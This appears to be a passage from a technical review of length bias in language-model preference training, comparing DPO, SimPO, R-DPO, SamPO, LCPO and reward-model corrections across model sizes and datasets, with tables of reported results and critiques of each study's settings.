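Li (2026) reports in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that the ranking of methods depends on model size. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, using preference pairs built from the models' own attempts at the 7,473 training problems. All methods used the same software framework (OXRL), data and optimiser. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test problems.

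| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO did worst at each of the three smaller sizes and best at 7B, including when compared with IPO and KTO, two other preference losses Li tested. Li attributes the reversal to scale and recommends SimPO for models of 7B and above trained with LoRA.

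At 1.5B, Li also compared DPO with 19 alternatives, and none was significantly better. SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO. These results are limited evidence about length control in general, because R-DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO were not among the alternatives. Li's "RDPO" uses a robust divergence penalty and is unrelated to R-DPO. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%. Like SimPO, it averages log-probabilities over tokens and has no reference model, so those two features alone cannot explain why SimPO did so badly. The SFT term in ORPO's loss may have helped, since plain SFT beat every preference loss in the table at this size.

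The reversal at 7B depends on the scoring rule. Strict matching accepts only a number that follows a fixed marker, while flexible matching takes the last number in the answer. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one, so its strict score mostly measures formatting. That also explains why the 3B model seemed so much weaker than the 1.5B model.

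| | DPO, strict | SimPO, strict | SimPO's lead | DPO, flexible | SimPO, flexible | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.18 | 43.44 | −7.74 | 49.81 | 43.06 | −6.75 |
| 3B | 16.45 | 6.90 | −9.55 | 42.91 | 40.56 | −2.35 |
| 7B | 83.85 | 85.82 | +1.97 | 84.99 | 80.97 | −4.02 |

(The figures for 1.5B and 3B come from single runs that preceded a fix to the random seeds, so some differ from those in the first table.)

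Under flexible matching, SimPO trails DPO at all three sizes, so the reversal disappears. But the flexible rule is also an imperfect measure of correctness. At 7B, SimPO scored 4.9 points higher under the strict rule than under the flexible one. This can happen when a model gives the right answer in the required format and then keeps writing, so that some other number comes last. Li attributes the difference to exceptionally good formatting, but it could also mean that SimPO's answers ran on. Answer lengths would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't report them. If each model is credited with the higher of its two scores, SimPO leads by only 0.8 points at 7B. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so that lead could easily be chance.

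SimPO's settings are also a problem. Li states that the DPO variants ran with their published defaults, but the appendix lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5. A value of 0.1 is usual for DPO but far too small for SimPO, whose loss averages over tokens.

With Li's settings, the target gap $\gamma/\beta$ is 5, so a pair's weight falls to one half only when the chosen answer's tokens are, on a geometric average, about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer's. A pair with no gap has a weight of 0.62, and a pair with a gap of 1 has a weight of 0.60. With the values Meng and colleagues chose for Llama-3-Instruct, these weights would be 0.80 and 0.25. Li's version of SimPO therefore gives nearly the same weight to pairs the model has learned and pairs it has not.

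Li also trained for three epochs. SimPO collapsed with the same combination of settings in Lu and colleagues' experiments, although Li's epochs were much shorter. The smaller models may therefore have scored poorly more because of unsuitable settings than because of their size.

The evaluation and training methods also changed with size. Li's prompts included eight worked examples for the 1.5B and 7B models but none for the 0.5B model, and such examples can show a model the expected format. In the core comparison, Li trained all the weights in models up to 3B, but only LoRA's added weights at 7B. Li repeated the 3B runs with LoRA and got similar scores, including 6.9% for SimPO both times. Li concludes that size caused the reversal, but the LoRA check relies on strict scores at 3B, which depend mostly on formatting. The study also did not include a 7B model with all its weights trained.

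Even at a fixed size, the ranking of methods changes with the test. Li's 1.5B models scored much lower with SimPO than with DPO on GSM8K, but about the same on MATH, a set of harder competition problems (26.7% with SimPO and 26.5% with DPO).

The GSM8K gap between SimPO and DPO also changes with the starting model. When Meng and colleagues tested their 7B and 8B models after training on general chat data, SimPO beat DPO by about half a point on Mistral-Base and 0.9 points on Llama-3-Instruct, but trailed it by 5.1 points on Mistral-Instruct and 7.1 on Llama-3-Base. Yet SimPO had the higher length-controlled win rate on all four, so GSM8K accuracy is a poor guide to quality at equal length. Because the gap varies this much among models of similar size, a 2-point lead on one 7B model is weak evidence of an effect of size.

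A better-tuned comparison at 8B also shows no advantage for SimPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) includes a search over four combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, with $\beta$ from 2 to 10, on an SFT model from AllenAI's Tülu 3 project. SimPO raised the average over 11 benchmarks by 5.2 points, about 1 point less than DPO. The model family was different from Li's and the set of tasks was broader, so this does not directly contradict Li's result, but it does not support a general rule that SimPO wins once models are large enough.

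### Evidence above 13 billion parameters

Lu and colleagues tested SamPO on one much larger model, built on Qwen1.5-72B. They trained it for one epoch on about 480,000 preference pairs, and a team of 30 annotators marked its answers as incorrect or acceptable. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers.

| | SFT | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 81.25 | 85.33 | 87.50 |
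| Logical reasoning | 69.52 | 73.25 | 83.57 |
| Role-play | 59.12 | 57.41 | 63.61 |
| Average | 69.96 | 72.00 | 78.23 |

Each category had 500 to 1,000 questions, so SamPO's lead over DPO in reading comprehension could be chance, but its 10-point lead in logical reasoning is too large to be chance. Human marking is a strength of this test. Annotators who only decide whether an answer is acceptable also have less reason to reward extra length than those who choose between two answers.

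Without answer lengths, however, the test cannot show that SamPO reduced verbosity at 72B. It also does not show that the benefit grows with size. On five automatic accuracy benchmarks, SamPO's average lead over DPO was 1.4 points for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.2 for Tulu2-13B. The 72B model was trained on different data and evaluated on a different test, so its larger lead may be unrelated to its size. Lu and colleagues say that scalability needs further experiments.

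Published training recipes show that developers use length control on large models, but the recipes provide little evidence of its effect. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. AllenAI then used it for the 8B and 70B models. The published 70B ablation compares learning rates on two mixtures of preference data, so it cannot show whether length normalisation was still the best choice at that size. AllenAI also chose the method based on overall performance, not answer length.

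*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applies the same loss to eight smaller models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, citing the Tülu 3 recommendation. The four largest use $\beta = 5$. In the earlier worked example, this gives an averaged margin of 0.15 and a weight of 0.46, compared with a weight of 0.499 at $\beta = 0.1$. Because the paper compares datasets and keeps the loss fixed, it does not show what any of these models gained over plain DPO. It also describes the DPO objective as inherently length-normalised, which is true of the variant it uses but not of the original loss.

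*Olmo 3* (2025), a later recipe from AllenAI, addresses length in the data. Before filtering, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs judged by GPT, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs built by delta learning. Delta learning pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and labels the stronger model's answer as chosen, without using a judge.

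In delta learning, the size of the models that write the data could cause length bias. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) measured answer lengths for several combinations of models. In pairs written by the 32B and 0.6B versions of Qwen3, the chosen answer was longer 81% of the time, and the median difference was 524 characters in its favour. In pairs from the 32B and 1B versions of OLMo 2, it was longer only 44% of the time, and the median difference was 8 characters in favour of the rejected answer. The large size gap therefore produced a strong length bias in one family and almost none in the other. By the earlier rough estimate, DPO would first push a model towards longer answers on the Qwen pairs and slightly towards shorter ones on the OLMo pairs.

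### Answer length from 0.5B to 70B

DPO still lengthens answers in models much larger than the Pythia models. In the Tulu 2 tests by Hu and colleagues, it made answers 39% to 45% longer at 7B, 13B and 70B, so a tenfold increase in size made little difference to the relative growth. Since the 1B model stood out in the Pythia study, size may matter mainly among very small models. This is tentative because the two studies used different data and measured different things.

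*BA-DPO* comes closest to measuring length control itself at different model sizes. DPO lengthened answers by 33% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 22% for Llama-3.1-8B, which fits the idea that small models depend more on length. R-DPO removed most of the added length on both. But the two models also differ in family and training method.

Length bias has been measured within one family at sizes up to 70B, but none of these studies trains several sizes of one family with and without a length-control method and reports both answer length and quality at equal length. It is therefore unknown whether a method's benefit grows, shrinks or stays the same as model size increases.

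## Does length control hold on other preference data?

Park and colleagues first tested R-DPO on one model and two datasets. They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH dialogues and on TL;DR summaries, with and without the length penalty, at three values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each run with the chosen answers in the dataset. At matched lengths, penalised runs with a small $\beta$ had win rates close to 20 points higher on HH and close to 15 points higher on TL;DR than unpenalised runs with $\beta = 0.5$.

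The penalty did not produce these gains alone, because the runs also differ in $\beta$. At the same $\beta$, the penalty still shortened answers considerably. The win rate rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. With 256 comparisons per run, two win rates must differ by about 7 points to be significant at the 90% level, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so keeping about the same win rate with much shorter answers is a good result on both datasets.

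The size of the penalty, $\alpha$, did not carry over from HH, and Park and colleagues give values from 0.05 to 0.5 for TL;DR. At the start of training, a pair whose chosen summary is 10 tokens longer than the rejected one has a weight of 0.38 with $\alpha = 0.05$ but 0.007 with $\alpha = 0.5$. Anyone repeating the TL;DR test would therefore need to search for $\alpha$ again.

### One model, opposite effects on length

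Lu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on HH and TL;DR, but measured wins against the SFT model. The last row of this table gives results for combining the DPO loss with ordinary SFT on the chosen answers.

| | HH, win rate (%) | HH, tokens | TL;DR, win rate (%) | TL;DR, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.49 | 250 | 60.98 | 54 |
| R-DPO | 68.95 | 246 | 58.13 | 47 |
| SamPO | 82.80 | 113 | 65.71 | 70 |
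| SimPO | 78.91 | 14.77 | 33.33 | 32 |
| DPO with SFT | 86.12 | 41 | 45.68 | 41 |

With the same model, SamPO's answers were 55% shorter than DPO's on HH but 29% longer on TL;DR. Summaries in TL;DR vary little in length, so SamPO has few surplus tokens to leave out. That could explain why it didn't shorten the model's summaries, but not why they were longer than DPO's. An iterative version of SamPO, which updates the reference model during training, produced summaries of 50 tokens, so the increase may also depend on the details of the run.

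Lu and colleagues found that R-DPO hardly shortened answers on HH, although Park and colleagues had found a large effect with the same model and data. This may not be a real failure to replicate. Lu and colleagues list the same average length, 246.28 tokens, for R-DPO and for an unrelated method, TDPO, so one of the figures could be a copying error.

SimPO's drop in length on HH is harder to dismiss. Its answers were 81% shorter than the dataset's chosen answers on HH and 16% shorter on TL;DR, yet it won far more often on HH. Lu and colleagues suspect that the forced choice between two answers explains this high win rate. Another possible explanation is that a small model makes fewer mistakes when it writes less, whereas a summary loses essential content when it is too short.

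Among the nine methods that Lu and colleagues tested, those with shorter answers mostly won more often on HH (rank correlation between length and win rate of −0.73) but less often on TL;DR (0.89). The study did not adjust these win rates for length, so a method that only shortens answers could look successful on HH and harmful on TL;DR.

### Pairs sorted by length

Lu and colleagues split UltraFeedback by whether the longer or shorter answer was preferred, which isolated one property of the data. Their full results for Tulu2-13B also include SamPO on the "long" subset and both methods on the whole dataset. Before this training, the model averaged 49.69 over the five accuracy benchmarks.

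| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| Full dataset | 51.97 | 52.81 |

SamPO made a large difference only when the chosen answer was always shorter. On those 27,000 pairs, it prevented the damage that DPO did, but it only brought the average back to the starting model's level.

About 60% of the gap between DPO and SamPO on these pairs comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format or word count. DPO lowered the IFEval score from 37.2 to 6.0, while SamPO left it at 33.9. DPO may have made answers too short to meet many of these instructions. That would fit the earlier estimate that DPO pushes towards shorter answers when the chosen answer is the shorter one, but Lu and colleagues do not report answer lengths for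 these runs. If so, SamPO corrected a bias towards short answers here, although researchers usually use it to correct a bias towards long ones.

### Why length normalisation might cause early stopping

SimPO divides by length to prevent verbosity, so its 15-token answers need explaining. As an explanation, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *REFA* that, for many coherent answers, the average log-probability per token rises with length, because later tokens are easier to predict from the text before them. Their measurements on UltraFeedback show this trend for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

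Suppose the first 50 tokens of a rejected answer have an average log-probability of −1.2 and the next 50 have −0.8, so the whole answer averages −1.0. With $\beta = 2$, keeping only the first half would raise SimPO's margin by 0.4, although the model would have learned nothing about why the answer was worse. Gupta and colleagues call this the URSLA shortcut and argue that it encourages models to end poor answers early.

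The example shows a weakness in the score, but not how training would lead the model to exploit it. The answers are fixed during training, so the model cannot cut them. It can only change the probabilities of their tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, which marks where an answer stops. For a rejected answer, the update lowers that token's probability, making the model less likely to stop there.

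Dividing by length could cause early stopping more directly, because the end token of a 20-token answer receives an update ten times larger than that of a 200-token answer. SimPO therefore promotes early stopping more strongly than it discourages late stopping when the short answer is chosen, and mainly discourages early stopping when the long answer is chosen. The net effect would depend on which answers are chosen in the dataset. Chosen answers in HH are slightly longer on average, so this mechanism alone cannot explain SimPO's collapse there.

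To prevent early stopping, Gupta and colleagues add a penalty for each answer:

$$\lambda\, P_\theta(\text{end at } |y|)\,\max(0,\, L - |y|)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the longest answer to the same prompt, and $P_\theta(\text{end at } |y|)$ is the probability of stopping where answer $y$ stops. This $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each token by which the answer falls short of $L$, and is unrelated to LD-DPO's discount. Like R-DPO's $\alpha$, it would probably need retuning when answer lengths change. On Mistral-Base, a larger $\lambda$ made answers longer, and $5\times10^{-5}$ gave the best balance between length and quality.

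On UltraFeedback, REFA reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.8% with Mistral-Base and 25.6% with Llama-3-Base, compared with published figures of 21.5% and 22.0% for SimPO. These leads can't be attributed to the stopping penalty alone, since REFA also learns from several answers per prompt instead of one pair. The tests also don't show whether the penalty would prevent the collapse on HH.

### When the model writes its own training data

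Many developers now repeat preference training in rounds. In each round, the model answers new prompts, a reward model or another scorer labels the answers, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. The preference data therefore change with the model, and any tendency it learns in one round can appear in the next round's data.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, followed a Mistral-7B SFT model through four such rounds. They first trained it with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs and then used 5,000 new prompts per round. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results.

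| | Characters per answer | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After the first DPO training | 1,409 | 9.93 |
| Four rounds of DPO | 1,709 | 13.13 |
| Four rounds, length penalty in the labels | 1,689 | 12.19 |
| Four rounds of R-DPO | 1,613 | 13.07 |
| Four rounds of SPA | 2,412 | 14.23 |
| Four rounds of Preference Feature Preservation | 1,187 | 15.24 |

R-DPO reduced the length of answers from DPO's 1,709 characters to 1,613, which removed about a third of the growth over the four rounds. Its win rate was within a tenth of a point of DPO's. Kim and colleagues had chosen $\alpha = 0.01$ because it gave the shortest answers after the first round, at 1,385 characters compared with 1,418 for DPO. By the fourth round, answers had grown by 228 characters despite the penalty. Either a setting that worked on the first round's data was too weak for later rounds, or the penalty worked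 poorly throughout.

The length penalty may not have worked as intended. In the first round, a tenfold larger $\alpha$ made answers longer, at 1,519 characters. The paper also prints the R-DPO loss with the length term outside the sigmoid, where it would be a constant and have no effect on training, though this is probably a misprint. If the R-DPO runs used the same $\beta$ of 0.01 as the DPO rounds, the ideal solution would multiply an answer's probability by 0.37 for every extra token. A 6% cut in length is surprisingly small for a penalty that strong, so this result is weak evidence about R-DPO in general.

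SPA, another method in the comparison, lengthened answers by 71%. It uses DPO's implicit reward to label the model's own answers. Park and colleagues found that this reward is linked to length on such answers, even in models trained with a length penalty, so longer answers can win more often in each new round.

Preference Feature Preservation uses SPA's labels but aims to preserve the mix of preferences in the original data. GPT-4o identifies features that may explain each human choice, such as conciseness, formality or depth. A classifier then assigns features to new prompts, and an adjustment keeps each feature's overall frequency the same as in the human data. GPT-4o turns the assigned features into instructions that the model follows when writing its answers.

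With this method, answers grew by only 5% over four rounds, from 1,135 to 1,187 characters. They started shorter than the other methods' answers because the first DPO training already included the instructions. The method's lead in quality may depend on the prompts. On UltraFeedback, its length-controlled win rate averaged 1.5 points higher than SPA's over three random seeds. On OpenHermesPreferences, which has different prompts, its lead after two rounds was only 0.3 points, less than the usual spread between seeds.

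Models that Gupta and colleagues trained with REFA for three rounds also showed signs of growing verbosity. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 37.4% to 52.2%, while the raw win rate rose from 38.7% to 60.3%. The gap between them widened from 1 to 8 points, and on Mistral-Instruct it widened from 1 to 6. This suggests that answers became longer each round, although quality at equal length also improved.

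### Training on shorter reasoning

Preference data can also favour short answers by design. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before answering a mathematics question, many of them unnecessary. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had two such models write 16 solutions to each problem in a training set. They kept the problems that the model solved every time, then labelled the shortest solution to each as chosen and the longest as rejected. Since both solutions were correct, training on these pairs taught the model to prefer the shorter one.

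Their loss, Length Controlled Preference Optimization (LCPO), first computes an answer's typical token probability $p$, the exponential of its average log-probability. It then compares the odds of the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)\right]$$

LCPO has no reference model and no hyperparameters in its loss. Training took 50 steps on about 800 pairs. The two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, were versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. The table shows changes from the starting model, and its last three benchmarks test general knowledge, science and common sense.

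| Benchmark | 1.5B, accuracy (points) | 1.5B, length | 7B, accuracy (points) | 7B, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +0.2 | −58% | −0.8 | −52% |
| GSM8K | −0.5 | −61% | +1.1 | −53% |
| Minerva-Math | +0.4 | −64% | +2.2 | −65% |
| AIME 2024 | +0.4 | −46% | −2.7 | −49% |
| AMC 2023 | −0.2 | −60% | −1.1 | −55% |
| OlympiadBench | +0.2 | −58% | −0.7 | −52% |
| MMLU | +0.4 | −70% | −1.1 | −55% |
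| GPQA-Diamond | +4.5 | −58% | +3.5 | −53% |
| WinoGrande | +0.8 | −80% | +1.0 | −64% |

Both models gave shorter responses on all nine benchmarks, including on subjects that were not in the training data. Accuracy changed little, although the 7B model lost some on four of the six mathematics tests. Its largest loss, on AIME, was equivalent to less than one of the 30 problems. This is good evidence that length control transfers between tasks, but not that it transfers between model families.

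The choice of training problems greatly affected answer length. Hong and colleagues repeated the 7B training with the same loss on problems of different difficulty and measured the length of the model's answers to MATH-500. Before training, these answers averaged 4,223 tokens.

| Training problems | Mean length of chosen solutions | Answer length after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 2,232 | 2,033 | 52% |
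| Solved sometimes | 3,637 | 2,468 | 42% |
| Never solved | 3,681 | 3,130 | 26% |
| All problems | 3,270 | 2,954 | 30% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that answers get longer as the chosen solutions get longer. Their figures only partly support this, because chosen solutions were shorter in the full set than in the "sometimes" set, but training on the full set produced longer answers. The length difference within each pair may also matter. Even when every training solution was wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by only 0.2 points, so the model seems to have learned about length from the solutions without learning their errors.

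The losses also had very different effects on length when the data favoured short answers. On MATH-500, LCPO shortened the 7B model's answers by 52%, DPO by 33% and SimPO by 11%. On GSM8K, SimPO left the length almost unchanged. So DPO, which usually makes answers longer, made them much shorter when the labels favoured brevity.

Length normalisation cannot be the only reason for SimPO's small effect, since LCPO also averages over tokens. Hong and colleagues point to SimPO's sensitivity to its hyperparameters when training data are limited. The difference may largely be one of scale. When $p$ is high, a small change in log-probability produces a larger change in log-odds, by a factor of about $1/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$, LCPO therefore acts roughly like SimPO with a $\beta$ of 10 and no target margin, whereas Meng and colleagues mostly used a $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5. A SimPO run with a larger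 $\beta$ would test this explanation.

### Correlations that remain when the labels are right

Correct labels do not prevent a model from learning to favour length. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study how DPO and related methods come to rely on spurious features, which correlate with quality in the training data but do not cause it. Their theory covers log-linear models, which score answers by a weighted sum of features. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) add that the problem remains even with unlimited, correctly labelled data.

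Moya and colleagues identify two ways a spurious feature can gain weight in a model. It may differ on average between chosen and rejected answers, as length does when chosen answers are longer. It may also correlate with the features that make an answer better. For example, if more complete answers are usually longer, a model can learn to favour length as well as completeness. Balancing a dataset so that chosen and rejected answers have the same average length would not necessarily remove this correlation. That may be why balancing failed to remove length bias from one of the three reward models that Singhal and colleagues tested.

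Their remedy is tie training, which adds pairs of answers with equal true value to the data. DPO could include each pair twice, once with each answer labelled as preferred, since the combined loss is lowest when the margin is zero. If the two answers differ in length, a model that favours the longer one incurs a higher loss. Such ties could weaken the preference for length without teaching the model that short answers are better.

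The evidence so far concerns spurious features in general more than answer length. Thornley and colleagues describe an experiment in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to choose between two hotels. The training data linked relevant features, such as ratings, to irrelevant ones, such as street numbers, and the tests removed or reversed those links. A street number is easier to separate from a hotel's quality than length is from an answer's quality.

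Another obstacle is that someone has to find or write the ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) tries to reduce the number needed by choosing the ties estimated to most affect the model's reliance on spurious features. For length, the harder task is deciding which pairs are ties. In Soumik's tests, three of the five judge models clearly preferred padded answers even with a simple prompt. Such judges would label many of the most useful ties as wins for the longer answer.

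## Do corrections to the reward model or its labels transfer better?

Developers can also correct length bias before they train the language model (the policy), either in the reward model or in the labels made from its scores. They can then train the policy with an ordinary loss. Since one corrected reward model can label data for many policies, this kind of correction mainly has to transfer between reward models.

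The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token or character, much as R-DPO does inside its loss. This works across reward models only if they all favour long answers, and by similar amounts. In *One Bias After Another*, DeBERTa favoured verbose answers to school mathematics problems, while the other four reward models favoured concise ones.

### Training quality and length apart

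Chen and colleagues proposed an early alternative, ODIN, in 2024. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a reward model with two linear output heads on one network. Training makes one head's score correlate with length and removes that correlation from the other head's score, which is used as the reward. But this kind of correlation measures only linear relationships. A reward that peaks at 200 tokens and falls off evenly on both sides could have zero correlation with length and still depend heavily on it.

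Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, try to remove curved relationships as well. Their method, DIR, trains a small classifier to predict from the reward model's activations which of two answers is longer. The reward model then learns to rank answers correctly while making that prediction as hard as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIR}} = \mathcal{L}_R + \lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i|H_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j|H_i)\Big]$$

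Here $B$ is the number of pairs in a batch, $H_i$ is the difference between the final-layer activations for the two answers, and $b_i$ records whether the chosen answer is the longer one. The classifier gives that label the probability $q(b_i|H_i)$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If the chosen answer is longer in half of the pairs and the classifier gives every correct label a probability of 90%, the bracket averages 1.10. If the classifier can only guess, the bracket is zero.

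Li and colleagues trained one reward model this way, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On RM-Bench, a test for reward models, the correlation between reward and length was 0.47, compared with 0.53 after ordinary training. No other method they tried produced a lower correlation, but most of it remained.

They then used the reward model to train two policies with PPO. Relative to the baseline, the average over nine accuracy benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 55.7% to 59.3% for OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT. Most of the gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Without it, the gain falls from 3.4 points to 0.9. A fixed length penalty lowered the average by 1.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and raised it by 0.9 for the SFT model, so its effect did not transfer even between two policies of the same family.

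The same term can be added to the DPO loss. Li and colleagues compared this version with R-DPO on Arena-Hard. The table shows win rates against the base model, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Policy | DPO | R-DPO | DPO with DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.1% (701) | 46.6% (691) | 49.1% (685) |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 38.6% (437) | 41.0% (407) | 45.3% (405) |

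R-DPO and DIR produced answers of nearly equal length, so length is unlikely to explain DIR's leads of 2.5 and 4.3 points over R-DPO. On the nine accuracy benchmarks, DIR improved on plain DPO by 1.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the SFT model, the paper reports a gain of 6.8 points, but its individual scores imply only 3.1. All these length tests used Llama models, so it is unclear whether DIR would work as well on a reward model from another family.

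### Stating the length requirement in the prompt

A reward model's scores can track length closely yet fail to reflect whether an answer meets a requirement such as "150 words or less". LIFT-DPO (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adds a maximum length to the prompts in preference data and swaps the labels when only the rejected answer meets the limit. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to minimum lengths and called the result LIFT-plus. Reward models trained on such data quickly learned to follow the length requirements but became worse at judging quality.

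Cai and colleagues therefore propose a response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model, which keeps the answer fixed and compares two prompts:

1. For a chosen answer $y_w$, they add a length requirement that the answer breaks, giving the prompt $x_1$. The answer should score higher with the original prompt $x$.
2. For a rejected answer $y_l$, they add a requirement that the answer meets, giving the prompt $x_2$. The answer should score higher with $x_2$.

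The loss for these comparisons is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rc}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x_1,y_w)\big)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y_l) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ balances the two parts. Because the same answer appears on both sides, simply favouring long answers does not reduce this loss. The model has to relate the answer's length to the requirement.

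Training combines these comparisons with the original pairs, and it needs the comparisons for both chosen and rejected answers. With only those for chosen answers, a reward model can succeed by giving a lower score to every prompt that mentions length. When Cai and colleagues left out the comparisons for rejected answers, accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 72.4% to 52.1%, below the 55.6% of an ordinary reward model.

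These accuracy figures come from test pairs that GPT-4o rewrote twice, making the chosen answer longer in one version and shorter in the other. A model that always picks the longer answer would therefore score 50%. All the data came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with human rankings.

| Reward model built on | Ordinary training | ODIN | Response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, base | 59.1 | 56.1 | 69.6 |
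| Qwen2-1.5B, instruct | 60.8 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 54.3 | 60.9 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 59.3 | 67.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 59.0 | 60.4 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 55.6 | 60.9 | 72.4 |

ODIN helped on five of the six models, by 1.3 to 8.2 points, and hurt on the base version of Qwen2-1.5B. The response-conditioned model gained at least 10 points on all six, which is good evidence that it transfers between these families and sizes. But it trained on about twice as many comparisons, and the results come from a single dataset, so we don't know how it would do on other preference data.

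Cai and colleagues also trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, using reward models built on two of the instruct models. With the 1.5B reward model, the policy's win rate against its starting model was 38.3% after ordinary reward training, 41.6% with ODIN and 44.1% with the response-conditioned model. With the 7B reward model, the figures were 40.3%, 45.0% and 49.3%. In both cases, answers were less than half as long with the response-conditioned model as with ordinary reward training.

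A DPO version, Rc-DPO, trains the policy directly on the same comparisons. This table gives win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval prompts, with average answer length in brackets.

| Policy | DPO | LIFT-plus | R-DPO | Rc-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 33.5% (517) | 31.7% (184) | 40.4% (583) | 45.4% (208) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 28.4% (261) | 25.7% (196) | 34.2% (235) | 44.6% (228) |
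| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 46.3% (436) | 40.2% (158) | 49.1% (466) | 58.1% (202) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 42.5% (248) | 47.9% (154) | 42.6% (216) | 64.3% (205) |

R-DPO's answers were longer than DPO's on both base models and shorter on both instruct models. Rc-DPO's were shorter on all four, averaging between 202 and 228, even though DPO's averages ranged from 248 to 517. LIFT-plus gave the shortest answers but won less often than DPO on three of the four models.

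### Subtracting a fitted length curve

Huang and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They treat each reward as the sum of the answer's true quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. If quality is unrelated to length on average, the mean reward at each length reveals the bonus. Their procedure, post-hoc reward calibration, has four steps:

1. Score a set of answers and record the length of each in characters.
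2. For each answer, fit a straight line to the rewards of answers of similar length, giving the closest lengths the most weight.
3. Repeat the fit with less weight on outliers.
4. Subtract the fitted value from the answer's reward.

Suppose answers of 1,000 characters have a mean reward of 2.0 and answers of 2,000 characters have a mean of 3.0. If we subtract the mean reward for each length, a 1,000-character answer with a reward of 2.4 scores 0.4 and a 2,000-character answer with a reward of 3.1 scores 0.1, so the shorter one wins. If a reward model penalises length, the mean reward falls as answers get longer, and subtracting it helps long answers instead.

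The next table compares this with a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character. It shows, for ten reward models, the rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs.

| Reward model | Uncorrected | Fixed penalty | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 0.41 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
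| GRM-Llama3-8B-sftreg | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-distill | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| FsfairX-Llama3 | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias | −0.04 | −0.30 | −0.04 |

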